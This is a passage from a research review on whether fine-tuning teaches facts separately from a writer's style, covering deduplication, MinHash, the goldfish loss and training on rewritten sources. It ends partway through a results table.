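Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) argue in *From Style to Facts* that style and facts are not different kinds of thing to a model, and that fine-tuning can teach both. Their first two experiments, on Google's since-superseded Gemini 1.5 Pro, seem to show the opposite. In one, they rewrote a chatbot's replies in ten tones, such as sarcastic, melancholic and sycophantic, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on 500 to 700 conversations in each tone. Another model then correctly matched 96.3% of the copies' replies to the copy that wrote them. In the other experiment, they fine-tuned the model on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, after its training data ended. It answered 11% of questions about the articles correctly.

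Besides teaching different things, style and facts, the two tasks differ in how much there is to learn and how closely the test resembles the training data. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a tone amounts to about five bits of information, or five yes-or-no answers, and every training conversation repeats them. The articles contained hundreds of separate facts, many of them numbers. The tone test also looked just like the training data, while the exam questions looked nothing like encyclopedia articles.

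To find out which differences mattered, they tested many combinations of them in nearly 4,000 experiments. The models learned 20, 200 or 4,000 facts about real entities, invented entities, or a persona they were to adopt. The facts came as articles, as questions and answers, or inside worked reasoning, with about 10,000 characters of training text per fact in every format. They kept only test questions that the model answered correctly five times out of five when it had the information in its context.

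Accuracy fell as the number of facts rose, even though the training data grew in proportion. Numbers were harder to learn than categories. A model would usually get the order of magnitude right but the figure wrong, for example saying that a campaign had 912 donors when it had 578. Facts about a persona were not clearly easier to learn than facts about the outside world, so a tone seems to be easy to learn because it contains little information and the data repeat it often. Five bits are enough to tell sarcasm from melancholy but surely not enough to specify a novelist's style, so this advantage may be smaller for a writer with a complicated style.

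The format mattered a great deal. Training on questions and answers gave the best or nearly the best results on every test except reasoning problems. It even beat training on articles when the test was to fill in a gap in an article. Information density can't explain the difference, because it was the same in all the formats. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models are bad at "random access", meaning they have trouble recalling a fact from the middle of a memorized document without first going through the text before it. For example, a model trained on an article about a shrub learns to predict "142 valleys" after a paragraph on mountains and rainfall. A question doesn't include that paragraph, but a model trained on questions has learned to produce the answer from the question alone.

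A low score after training on articles may therefore mean that the model learned the fact and cannot retrieve it. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) separates the two in controlled experiments. Models learned facts through one form of request and learned to answer other forms separately, and that second ability carried over to other facts. For anyone trying to avoid a writer's style, the advantage of questions and answers is convenient, because the format that helps recall also discards most of the writer's sentences. (Rewording a source in other ways improves recall too.)

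### Knowing which words go together

A correct answer can still rest on something less than knowledge of a fact. If a model often sees "Paris" near "France" and "capital", it can learn that these words occur together and answer "Paris" for that reason alone. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, tested for this with facts about invented places, for example that the capital of Andoria is Copperton. They compared two ratios:

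$$\frac{p(\text{Copperton} \mid \text{the capital of Andoria is})}{p(\text{another city} \mid \text{the capital of Andoria is})} \qquad \frac{p(\text{Copperton} \mid \text{the capital of Andoria is})}{p(\text{Copperton} \mid \text{the capital of Andoria is not})}$$

A model that has learned the fact should score high on both ratios. A model that has learned only which words go together will score high on the left-hand ratio but close to 1 on the right-hand one, because the word "not" has no effect on it. Models trained on plain statements showed this second pattern, even when the training text phrased each fact in ten ways.

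The researchers also wrote passages in which the right pair of words appears together no more often than wrong pairs. Such a passage gives each of three cities a colour, then says that the capital of Andoria has the colour green, so the reader has to use the colour to connect the country to the city. Llama 3 8B answered simple questions perfectly whether it was trained on plain statements or on these indirect passages. On questions that required combining two facts, such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for, it scored 38.8% after the plain statements and 92.5% after the indirect passages.

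The two kinds of learning were also in different parts of the network. Undoing the changes in the middle layers removed the word associations, while the more flexible knowledge depended on the lowest third of the layers. Resetting the upper two-thirds and training again on the same plain statements raised the two-fact score to 51.2%.

This finding weakens one part of the PubMed experiment. A model could come to prefer true abstracts to altered ones only by learning which medical terms usually appear together, so even the slow rise in the factual ratio may overstate what the models knew. The finding also means that removing a writer's style does not guarantee better learning. Ten neutral rewordings that all put "Vessey Bridge" beside "1911" may teach a model little more than that the two terms appear together.

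### How a fact takes hold

Models may learn facts slowly because they first have to develop a way to look them up. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people. They tested each person's details in sentence patterns the model had never seen used for that person, so memorized wording couldn't help. The models quickly learned which birthplaces and employers were common overall, but then went through a long plateau when they had learned almost nothing about any individual. The plateau's length grew nearly in proportion to the number of people. During the plateau, the models developed the internal connections that link a name to its details. They learned individual facts, such as where each person was born, only afterwards. Later fine-tuning on new people quickly damaged what the models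 had stored about the old ones.

A model learns a fact much faster if it already half knows it. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, taught Llama 3.1 8B the identifier codes of 800 medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. Accuracy rose from 2.8% to 71.9% over 20 passes through the data. Before training, the researchers had asked the model for each code 50 times, with some randomness in the sampling. Codes that it got right at least once took an average of 2.9 passes to learn, against 11.4 for the others. Arbitrary codes are unusually hard facts to learn, but the result fits the explanation for style's head start, since the model already half knows a common style before fine-tuning.

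Fine-tuning can also improve answers without adding any facts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) separates this effect from learning new facts by training on a mixture of facts the model already knew and facts it did not. Improvement on the known facts reflects learning the task's format, and only improvement on the unknown facts counts as new knowledge.

### Copying a stronger model's manner

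Early attempts to transfer skills between models mostly transferred style. In 2023 many developers fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the results nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this approach in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using models of up to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of training data. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best model's answers equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

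Training brought the models' style much closer to ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model also used a list 13% of the time before this training and 81% after it. A second answer from ChatGPT used one 83% of the time. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 99% after the first 20 million tokens of training data. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the models did no better than before, or did worse. The 13-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions, a test of general knowledge, fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. The crowdworkers often missed the errors in the models' confident, well-organized answers.

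In the same study, imitation did improve performance when the data concentrated on the task. The model's score rose to 27 after it was trained on 6,000 short questions and answers resembling those in Natural Questions. The model learned only how ChatGPT writes from the broad collection of conversations, because that was all the examples had in common.

### Form and correctness in worked reasoning

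By 2025, developers were training models on reasoning traces, in which a stronger model works through a problem at length before answering, trying approaches and abandoning some of them. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 17,000 traces and raised its score on a hard mathematics competition from 16.7% to 56.7%. They then damaged a smaller set of 4,618 traces in various ways to find out which parts the model had learned from. The scores below are averages over four mathematics tests.

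| Traces used for training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.2% |
| Correct and undamaged | 66.3% |
| All reaching a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Steps in shuffled order | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the written-up solution | 49.5% |
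| Steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

Training on traces with wrong answers, or with most of their digits wrong, lowered the model's score by only a few points, but shuffling the steps erased nearly all of its gains. Copying the vocabulary of reasoning did not help. After training on shuffled traces, the model opened over 92% of its replies with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider.

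*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found the same tolerance of errors in several more models. Yu and colleagues collected 48,000 traces for 3,000 problems and sorted them by whether the final answer was right. Training only on the wrong traces gave 97.7% of the accuracy of training only on the right ones, and 94.7% of the improvement over the original model. Models even improved on problems for which they had seen only wrong solutions. Yu and colleagues conclude that traces mainly teach a model to organize what it already knows, by breaking a problem into parts and keeping a long derivation going.

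This does not mean correctness is unimportant, because a trace with a wrong answer may contain many sound steps, and these models had already learned plenty of mathematics. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) checked individual steps in a medical model's reasoning before and after training on traces. On questions that both versions answered correctly, the share of steps with an error rose from 22.1% to 37.5%, excluding steps that the checkers could not settle. The model had learned to produce reasoning that looked right but contained more mistakes, which is a problem when readers rely on the explanation as well as the answer.

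The most useful result for separating skill from style is that learning a skill depends much more on the order of the reasoning steps than on their wording, although both are part of how a text is written. Removing every "wait", for example, leaves the skill mostly intact. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) uses this dependence on order to stop competitors from training on a model's reasoning. It moves each intermediate conclusion in front of the steps that led to it. People can still follow the reordered text, perhaps more easily, but a student model must produce each conclusion before doing the work, which is much harder to learn. A rewriter that tidies a text by putting the main point first could do the same damage by accident.

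Limiting the number of trainable weights won't separate the two either. Li and colleagues found that low-rank adapters learned to reason about as well as fully fine-tuned models, so a small adapter meant to capture style might learn this kind of skill as well. Some habits are part of both style and skill. If a mathematician always tries the smallest case first, that is a good method and also a recognizable part of their style, so a model that learns the method will show that part of the style too. The bridge-builder's "Knock. Walk a yard. Knock again" can safely be reworded to sound less blunt, but a summary saying that rotten timber sounds dull would keep the fact and omit the procedure.

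## Removing repeated text and skipping tokens

Deduplication and token skipping are simple ways to reduce verbatim memorization without rewording the text, which could drop a step from a procedure. Deduplication deletes extra copies of a text so that the model trains on each passage less often. Token skipping keeps the copies but leaves some of their tokens out of the loss. Both methods work well for preventing memorization of exact wording, but they do little to stop the model from learning the text's style.

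### Finding the copies

*DataComp-LM* (2024), a study of how to build training sets, describes several kinds of duplicate web pages: exact copies, pages that differ only in a header or footer, and mostly original pages that share long stretches of boilerplate. Searching for repeated passages catches different duplicates than searching for similar documents does.

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, built a tool for each search. The first tool joins the whole dataset into one sequence and lists every suffix (the text from a given position to the end) in alphabetical order. If two websites quote the bridge-builder, the suffixes that begin "Never ask your eyes" are next to each other in the list. One pass down the list therefore finds every repeat. When two documents share at least 50 tokens in a row, the tool deletes the passage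 from one of them.

The second tool splits each document into overlapping runs of words, called n-grams, and compares the two sets of n-grams, $A$ and $B$, by their Jaccard similarity:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The Jaccard similarity of two documents is the number of n-grams they share divided by the number that occur in either. For example, "Vessey Bridge opened in 1911 and still stands" contains seven two-word n-grams. A version that gives the year as 1934 also contains seven, and the two sentences share five, so they contain nine different n-grams in total and their similarity is 5/9, or 0.56. "The bridge at Vessey dates from 1911 and has not fallen down" contains 11 and shares only "1911 and" with the first sentence, so their similarity is 1/17, or 0.06. By this measure, a sentence with the wrong date is a much closer match than one that reports the same facts in other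 words.

Lee and colleagues used runs of five words. Changing one word in a 500-word page alters at most five of its 496 runs, so the two versions have a similarity of about 0.98.

Comparing every pair among hundreds of millions of pages would take too long, so the tool estimates similarity with a method called MinHash. A hash function gives each n-gram a random-looking number, always the same one for the same n-gram, and the tool notes the smallest number in each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity, because any n-gram in either document is equally likely to have it, and the documents agree only if they share that n-gram. The tool uses 9,000 such values, in 450 groups of 20, and picks out pairs that agree on every value in at least one group. For a pair with similarity $s$, the probability of this is

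$$1 - (1 - s^{20})^{450}$$

which comes to 99.5% when $s$ is 0.8 and 0.04% when $s$ is 0.5. A slower comparison, which counts the edits needed to turn one document into the other, then confirms or rejects each pair.

### What removing copies achieved

Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence about wedding designs 61,036 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on C4 and on two deduplicated versions of it, then had each model write 100,000 texts without a prompt. After one pass through the original data, 1.9% of the tokens a model produced were in passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. The figure was 0.19% after removing similar documents and 0.14% after removing repeated passages. The models trained on deduplicated data predicted other text at least as well as those trained on the original.

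Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel argued in 2022 that deduplication also reduces privacy risks, and deduplication soon became routine. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023), which describes a 1.6-terabyte multilingual dataset, cites better performance and less memorization as reasons to deduplicate. The ROOTS team first used a method that finds similar documents, but it wrongly matched long documents, so they searched the long documents for repeated passages instead.

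Large models can memorize some texts from a single pass, though. *Democratizing AI* (2025) describes training Meta's Llama models further on Wikipedia articles, in groups of 200. Even after six passes, models with up to 13 billion parameters could reproduce the last 50 tokens of fewer than 1% of the articles. Two 70-billion-parameter models could do so for about 5% of the articles after one pass, and for 47% and 67% after six. The test favoured recall, because it came straight after training and the models had probably seen Wikipedia before. Even so, the results suggest that perfect deduplication would not stop a large model from memorizing some text.

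### Frequency, corpus size and timing

The best-controlled evidence on repetition comes from *Hubble* (2025). Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same deduplicated web text, and added book passages, news-like Wikipedia articles, invented biographies and test questions to the data for one model in each pair. They chose at random how often each text would appear, from 0 to 256 times, and removed any matching documents from the rest of the data. A difference in recall between texts with 4 and 64 copies must therefore come from the number of copies, not from one text being easier or more famous. The added texts made up only 0.08% of the smaller training set.

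Memorization rose with the number of copies of a text, but a model with 8 billion parameters memorized a text less well from the same number of copies among 500 billion tokens than among 100 billion. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus, and they recommend diluting sensitive texts with more data. Dilution helps little in fine-tuning, where a company's manuals or an author's novels may be the whole training set.

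The number of copies needed also depends on the test. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens gave measurably higher probabilities to Wikipedia passages that appeared four times in its training data, but it reproduced more of the text word for word only when passages appeared 16 times.

Memorization also depended on when the texts appeared in training. Wei and colleagues trained six smaller models, including the added texts in only one half or one quarter of each model's training. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it memorized more than a model trained on them throughout. Putting sensitive texts early is therefore a simple precaution, but the added texts included biographies and test questions as well as prose, so the model probably forgets facts along with wording.

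### Altered copies

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much a partly altered copy contributes to memorization. They trained four small models further on data containing 100-token passages and altered versions of them. They then tested how well an attacker could use a model's probabilities to tell passages in its training data from similar ones that were not. By repeating the test with exact copies, they could express the value of an altered copy as a fraction of an exact one. These are the results for GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters:

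| Altered copy | Value in exact copies |
|---|---|
| A random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced at random | 0.54 |
| Chunks reordered, reversing 10% of token pairs | 0.53 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

Shared tokens mattered much more than shared meaning. A copy with 15 random replacements, which badly damage the sense, had 0.43 times the effect of an exact copy, more than any of the paraphrases. Of the three models tested, GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases with the largest effect, but they also kept the most of the original wording. The balance between tokens and meaning could be different in larger models trained from scratch.

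Slightly altered copies of passages are common even in SlimPajama, a dataset from which developers had already removed similar documents. Shilov and colleagues examined passages there with about 1,000 exact copies and found that each had roughly 4,000 more copies that differed by no more than 14 edits. Deleting repeated 50-token sequences would still leave about 2,500 altered copies within 20 edits of each passage. Deleting shorter repeats too would remove more of these copies, but it would also remove more useful text and leave gaps in more documents.

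### The goldfish loss

Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, changed the training objective and left the data alone. The model still reads the full text, but the loss counts only some of the tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{goldfish}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{i=1}^{L} G_i \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i};\, \theta)$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens in the text, $G_i$ is 1 if token $i$ counts toward the loss and 0 if the loss skips it, and $|G|$ is the number of tokens that count. On average the loss skips one token in $k$. The model is never trained to predict the skipped tokens in that passage, so it has to guess them when reciting, and after a wrong guess it usually continues with different text. Hans and colleagues calculate that a model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.999 will recite 256 tokens perfectly 77% of the time. If it has to guess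 every third token, and gives the right one a probability of 0.95, the chance of a perfect recitation falls to about 1%.

The loss has to skip the same tokens every time the passage appears. If it skipped a random quarter of the tokens each time and the passage appeared ten times, the chance of skipping a particular token all ten times would be $(1/4)^{10}$, about one in a million, so the model would eventually learn the whole passage. Skipping every fourth token by position also fails, because a new headline at the top of the page changes which tokens are skipped.

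Hans and colleagues therefore use a hash function to turn the previous 13 tokens into a number between 0 and 1, and skip the next token if the number is below $1/k$. The decision is the same wherever those 13 tokens appear. Using much less context would damage useful knowledge. With only seven tokens, for example, the model might never learn to finish "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power".

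In their harshest test, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 Wikipedia articles 100 times. It memorized 84 of them with ordinary training and none with the goldfish loss at $k = 4$. The goldfish model still learned much of what the articles said. Its continuations scored 75% on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning to the originals, compared with 97% after ordinary training and 5% for a model that had not trained on the articles. This is good evidence that the model learned the content without the wording, though the score is rough and did not test whether the model could answer questions.

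In a more realistic test, Hans and colleagues repeated 2,000 articles 50 times within 20 billion tokens of training data. Skipping a third or a quarter of the tokens reduced recall almost to the level of a model that had never seen the articles. Scores on standard benchmarks did not consistently fall. However, skipping tokens requires more training, since a model that skips a quarter of its tokens must process 26.7 billion to learn from 20 billion. Attackers can also still detect which texts the model was trained on. With $k = 4$, one attack identified 88.5% of the training articles while wrongly flagging only one unseen article in 1,000.

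### Tests on larger models

Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, compared ordinary and goldfish training at three model sizes, on 83 billion tokens that included passages from old books. In goldfish training, they skipped only 2% of tokens, using the previous 50 tokens to decide whether to skip each one. They scored the overlap between the models' output and the original passages on a scale where 1 is a perfect copy and unrelated texts score about 0.18. After 128 exposures, the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on most passages, while the goldfish models stayed below 0.4. Benchmark results were similar, and the largest goldfish model did slightly better than its ordinary counterpart on most benchmarks. Goldfish training reduced memorization but didn't eliminate it, and recall still tended to rise with model size and exposure.

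The largest test is in *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss family of open models. Its developers used the same settings to train models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Average overlap stayed at about 0.18 even for passages that appeared 128 times. There was no matching model trained with the ordinary loss, however, and 128 copies are about 180 times more diluted in 15 trillion tokens than in Xu and colleagues' 83 billion. By Hubble's results, dilution alone would have prevented some of the memorization. (The most memorized passages were stronger when the model met them earlier in training, the reverse of Hubble's finding, but the early and late passages came from different texts.)

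The failures in *Apertus* were mostly passages from famous works. Of 10,672 passages, 22 scored at least 0.7, and all 22 came from texts such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems and the US Constitution. Websites reproduce these texts with different line breaks and spacing, and a single changed token gives a different hash, so the loss skips different tokens in each version. By training on several versions, the model learns the whole passage. Altered copies therefore weaken token skipping as well as deduplication. Standardizing the text before hashing should help with spacing, but not with textual differences between editions.

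### Why an author's style survives

Deduplication removes repeated passages, but an author can keep the same style without repeating any. The bridge-builder could write twenty books of commands, fragments and insults to body parts without reusing a sentence. The books' Jaccard similarity would be close to zero, and neither tool would delete a word. In the PubMed experiment, too, the models learned academic style from many different abstracts. Deduplication can still change how much influence a style has. If 200 newspapers carry the same column, keeping one copy makes the columnist's share of the training data much smaller. That may protect the model's default style, but the model can still learn to imitate the columnist from the remaining columns.

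Token skipping leaves even more of the style in place. With $k = 4$, three quarters of a novel's tokens still count towards the loss, which is plenty for learning a writer's habits. The hash also skips a token only after one exact sequence, while a habit appears after many different ones. If the loss skips the second "crooked" in "crooked, crooked", it will probably still count the repeated word the next time the builder doubles one. Basing the hash on only two or three tokens would stop the model from learning some favourite phrases, but also many names and ordinary expressions.

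In the goldfish study, Hans and colleagues trained a model on the start of the first Harry Potter novel, then prompted it with the opening words about the Dursleys. The model soon departed from Rowling's text and wrote, "They were not witches, were they? They were not wizards, were they?" The sentences are new, but they have something of the Dursleys' anxious respectability. This is weak evidence that the model still learned Rowling's style, because it is only one example, the prompt had already set the tone, and the study did not measure style.

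### Facts lost with the copies

Removing repeats can also keep the model from learning some facts, especially rare ones. A well-known fact appears on many pages in different words, so it survives deduplication. A rare fact may appear only in one press release that 16 websites copied, and deduplication can leave the model with one copy to learn from instead of 16. In Hubble, the 8-billion-parameter model filled in missing details from biographies with nearly 100% accuracy when it had trained on 16 copies and the prompt supplied most of the rest. It did worse with fewer copies. Lee and colleagues did not study this loss, but they mention that answering questions without a source in view depends on memorization. They also warn that credits are often repeated across documents, so deduplication might remove them and the model might learn the content of a text but not who it came from.

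Similar documents can also contain different facts. In Wikipedia, Lee and colleagues' second tool matched pages about two different Hum Awards, a Pakistani television prize, because the pages followed the same template. Shilov and colleagues found the same problem in articles about French communes, which differ in little besides the name and a few details. Deleting all but one such page removes the facts about every other award or commune.

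The goldfish loss carries a smaller risk. If a date is a single token and appears in only one text, skipping a quarter of the tokens creates a one-in-four chance of missing it, and extra copies with the same wording do not help. If five texts state the date in different words, the chance of missing it every time is about one in 1,000. Varied wording would also help with deduplication, because the tools would keep most of the restatements. By Shilov and colleagues' estimates, each paraphrase would add only an eighth to a third as much to memorization of the original as another exact copy would.

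## Training on rewritten versions of the source

Few sources state the same fact in several different ways, but a language model can write more versions. Developers give the source to one model, the rewriter, and train another model on the rewriter's output. If they keep the original out of the training data, the second model never has to predict the author's sentences. Rewriting can therefore remove far more of an author's wording and style than deduplication or token skipping, and it often improves fact recall. The result depends heavily on the rewriter, though, which may drop facts, add new ones or keep the author's phrases.

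### From source to training data

Projects differ in the details, but the usual steps are these:

1. Split the source into pieces that the rewriter can handle, such as paragraphs or chapters.
2. Give each piece to the rewriter with a prompt that specifies the new form and what must stay the same. For a medical report, the prompt might require every diagnosis, dose and date.
3. Check that the facts survived. The simplest check searches each new version for a list of required names and figures, and rejects any version that lacks one.
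4. Mix the accepted versions with general text, so that the model keeps its other abilities.
5. Train on the mixture with the ordinary next-token loss.

A paraphrase keeps the source's content, order and form. An auxiliary view presents the content in another form, such as a textbook chapter or a blog post, and usually explains more. Bare question–answer pairs reduce the source to single facts. Here is the bridge-builder's passage in each form:

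| Form | Rewritten passage |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Vessey Bridge dates from 1911 and stands a hand out of true. To check that a beam is sound, do not trust its appearance. Tap it, move along a yard and tap again. A dull note means rot. |
| Auxiliary view (textbook chapter) | Inspectors find decay in timber by sounding it. They strike a beam about once a yard and compare the notes. Healthy wood rings, while rotten wood gives a dull thud. Looking is not enough, because a beam can decay inside while its surface stays intact. Old bridges such as Vessey, which dates from 1911 and stands a hand out of true, need this test regularly. |
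| Bare question–answer pairs | When did Vessey Bridge go up? In 1911. How far out of true is it? A hand. What does a dull note from a beam mean? Rot. |

The textbook version adds claims the builder never made, such as that healthy wood rings. These claims may well be true, but a model trained on this version will learn them along with the builder's own. The question–answer pairs keep the facts but omit the procedure for testing a beam. As the invariance argument implies, whoever writes the prompts decides what counts as content.

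### Why rewording helps a model recall facts

In the classic experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023, *Physics of Language Models*) invented 100,000 people and used templates to write a six-sentence biography of each, giving a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half. Part 3.2 of the series (2023) gives the average accuracy as 9.7% when each person had a single biography and 96.6% when each had five in different words, with the sentences in shuffled order.

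The models trained on a single biography of each person had memorized the biographies but could not answer questions about them. To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li located each fact using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. Suppose a biography always gives Anya Forger's birthday, home town, university, and subject, Communications, in that order. The model can predict "Communications" from all the preceding words, so training does little to connect the subject with her name. The probes showed that such facts were spread over the other words of the biography, so the name alone, which is all a question supplies, wasn't enough to retrieve them. When the words and their order varied, the model stored nearly all the facts on the name itself, presumably because the name was the only clue that always came first.

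Rewording the biographies of some people also raised accuracy for people who had only one biography. The models had apparently learned a general way to store facts about a person, which fits the later finding that models develop a lookup mechanism before they learn individual facts. Models that saw questions about half of the people during pretraining also did well, correctly answering 86.6% of questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography.

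Allen-Zhu and Li recommended rewriting rare but important texts before pretraining, because fine-tuning often comes too late to fix the problem. They thought a small model could do the rewriting, since it can reword facts it doesn't already know. However, their biographies had no author's style to lose. The experiment with invented places also suggests that rewording is not enough if every version makes the same plain statement.

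### Paraphrases compared with auxiliary views

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, tested this on real documents. (This is a different Lee from the one who studied deduplication.) They collected 36 documents published after the OLMo 2 models' training data ended: 12 computer science papers, 12 US federal appeals court opinions and 12 medical case reports. They searched OLMo 2's pretraining data for each title and ten sentences from each document, and found no matches.

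GPT-4.1 paraphrased the documents one paragraph at a time. GPT-5-mini wrote the auxiliary views, which were textbook chapters, blog posts and forum-style questions with explanatory answers. Lee and colleagues then trained the OLMo 2 models for 100 more steps, with each batch combining text about the documents and ordinary web text. They compared four kinds of text about the documents: the originals alone, the originals in rotation with nine paraphrases, the originals and paraphrases plus auxiliary views, and auxiliary views alone. Every model saw the same number of tokens about the documents, so those trained on auxiliary views saw the originals less often or never.

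To test factual recall, they took informative sentences from the originals and turned each into a self-contained statement that ended with the answer. One statement, about a method for training models on human preferences, is that a constraint keeps the model close to its starting point and also maintains "the generation diversity". The score is the log-probability the model assigns to those final words. There were 6,435 such statements, and another 430 that required the model to combine facts and infer something the document did not state. Most also had a multiple-choice version.

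In one run, the researchers closely copied the conditions of pretraining by resuming the 7-billion-parameter model from a late checkpoint with its original data stream, learning-rate schedule and internal optimizer settings. Each batch had 1,024 sequences. In the results below, a log-probability closer to zero is better.

| Text about the documents | Factual log-probability | Factual multiple choice | Inference log-probability | Inference multiple choice |
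|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | -16.30 | 0.343 | -14.79 | 0.413 |
| Originals | -10.00 | 0.372 | -12.85 | 0.421 |
| Originals and paraphrases | -10.33 | 0.375 | -12.53 | 0.417 |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | -9.56 | 0.403 | -10.82 | 0.492 |
| Auxiliary views only | -11.99 | 0.423 | -10.62 | 0.509 |

Training on auxiliary views alone gave the highest multiple-choice accuracy on facts, 0.423, compared with 0.372 for training on the originals. These are gains of 8.0 and 2.9 percentage points over the starting point. Training on paraphrases was barely better than repeating the originals.

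Batch size explains much of the disappointing result for paraphrases. With 64 sequences in a batch, a model trained on originals alone improved for about 20 exposures, then overfitted and got sharply worse, while with paraphrases it kept improving for about 40. Larger batches contain more general text, which also prevents overfitting, so at 256 sequences models did about equally well on inference with or without paraphrases. Lee and colleagues think batch size is why earlier studies disagreed. Allen-Zhu and Li found large gains from paraphrasing with batches of 96, while another group found that it made factual learning worse with batches of 2,048.

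The advantage of auxiliary views grew with model size, from a small gain at 1 billion parameters to the largest gain at 32 billion. Textbooks, blogs and forum answers worked about equally well. Views from eleven rewriter settings also performed similarly, with factual accuracies between 0.385 and 0.405, compared with 0.377 for paraphrases in the same setup. The rewriter that knew least about the subjects wrote the most effective views, which makes it unlikely that the trained model was mainly learning the rewriter's own knowledge.

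The experiment covered only three fields and lasted only 100 steps. The comparison with auxiliary views written by people had a result in the same direction, but it is only suggestive because it covered two documents.

### Is the gap a sign of facts without wording?

The model trained only on auxiliary views chose the right answer more often than the model trained on the originals, but it gave a lower probability to the answer's exact words. If the reported log-probabilities use natural logarithms, training on the originals made the target phrases about 540 times as probable as before, on a geometric average, while training on auxiliary views made them about 74 times as probable. We would expect this pattern from a model that had learned facts without their wording, and two other results support that interpretation.

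About 70% of the factual targets appear exactly in the originals and 60% somewhere in the paraphrases, but only 33% appear in the auxiliary views. The model trained on auxiliary views therefore had to predict many phrases it had never seen in this material. Its disadvantage was limited to predicting phrases from the documents. On the inference questions, whose answers were about as common in the auxiliary views as in the originals, it had the best log-probability of all.

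Part of the gap may arise because a blog post can leave out a detail. If none of the views mentions generation diversity, the model misses the fact as well as the phrase. Multiple choice is also the easier test, because the right answer is among the options. The targets are only a few words long, far below the 50 tokens that researchers usually require as evidence of verbatim memorization, and the study did not measure style. The gap is encouraging evidence that a model can learn facts without the source's phrasing, but it doesn't show how completely the model separated the two.

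Lee and colleagues suggest an explanation for the better answers, though not specifically for the lower log-probability: several conceptual treatments of a subject give the model a more general internal representation, which helps it remember particular facts. To support this, they measured how far training moved the weights in the layers where models are thought to store much of their knowledge. Paraphrases moved the weights most, and adding auxiliary views reduced the movement. They take this to mean that a model has to change more to absorb different phrasings of one treatment than to combine different treatments. This is plausible, but smaller changes to the weights are indirect evidence of understanding.

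The Hubble project measured the effect of wording more directly. Wei and colleagues took pairs of sentences with the same meaning, added one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, to the training data, and later checked which of the two the model assigned a higher probability. Models began to assign a higher probability to the version they had been trained on after as few as four copies, so even a little exposure to an original can make its wording more likely.

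A separate experiment used GPT-4.1-mini to rewrite each invented biography once for every time it would appear in training, and kept only versions that contained every detail about the person. Given the rest of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on exact copies always picked the missing detail from a list, while the model trained on paraphrases did so 89% of the time. When the prompt gave only a name, the model trained on paraphrases did better on the most repeated biographies. Which kind of training text works better seems to depend on whether the test supplies the original context.

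However, the 1-billion-parameter model could not produce the details from a name alone. After training on paraphrased exam questions, models of both sizes scored no better than chance on the original questions. The two Hubble experiments used different texts, so they don't show whether a model trained only on paraphrased biographies would still prefer the original template.

### Choosing the forms automatically

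If different treatments help more than different words, someone has to choose treatments that suit each text. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had the model choose these. It first proposes ways to study a particular document, such as putting a historical period on a timeline, linking a new fact to something better known or inventing an analogy. It then applies each strategy to the document and writes out the result. *EVE* (2026), a project on models for Earth observation, uses a plain prompt for the second step that gives the strategy and the text and asks for the resulting document with no introduction.

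Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Instruct*, went in the opposite direction, towards bare facts. Their pipeline lists the people, companies and products in a text, extracts facts about each in several passes, and makes sure that each fact names its subject. It then removes duplicates, paraphrases each fact, and pairs it with a request such as "Tell me a fact about" the company. Both groups tested their methods on versions of Llama 3.1 8B, with these results (percentages of questions correct):

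| Training text | Obscure facts from Wikipedia | Invented companies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 0.0 |
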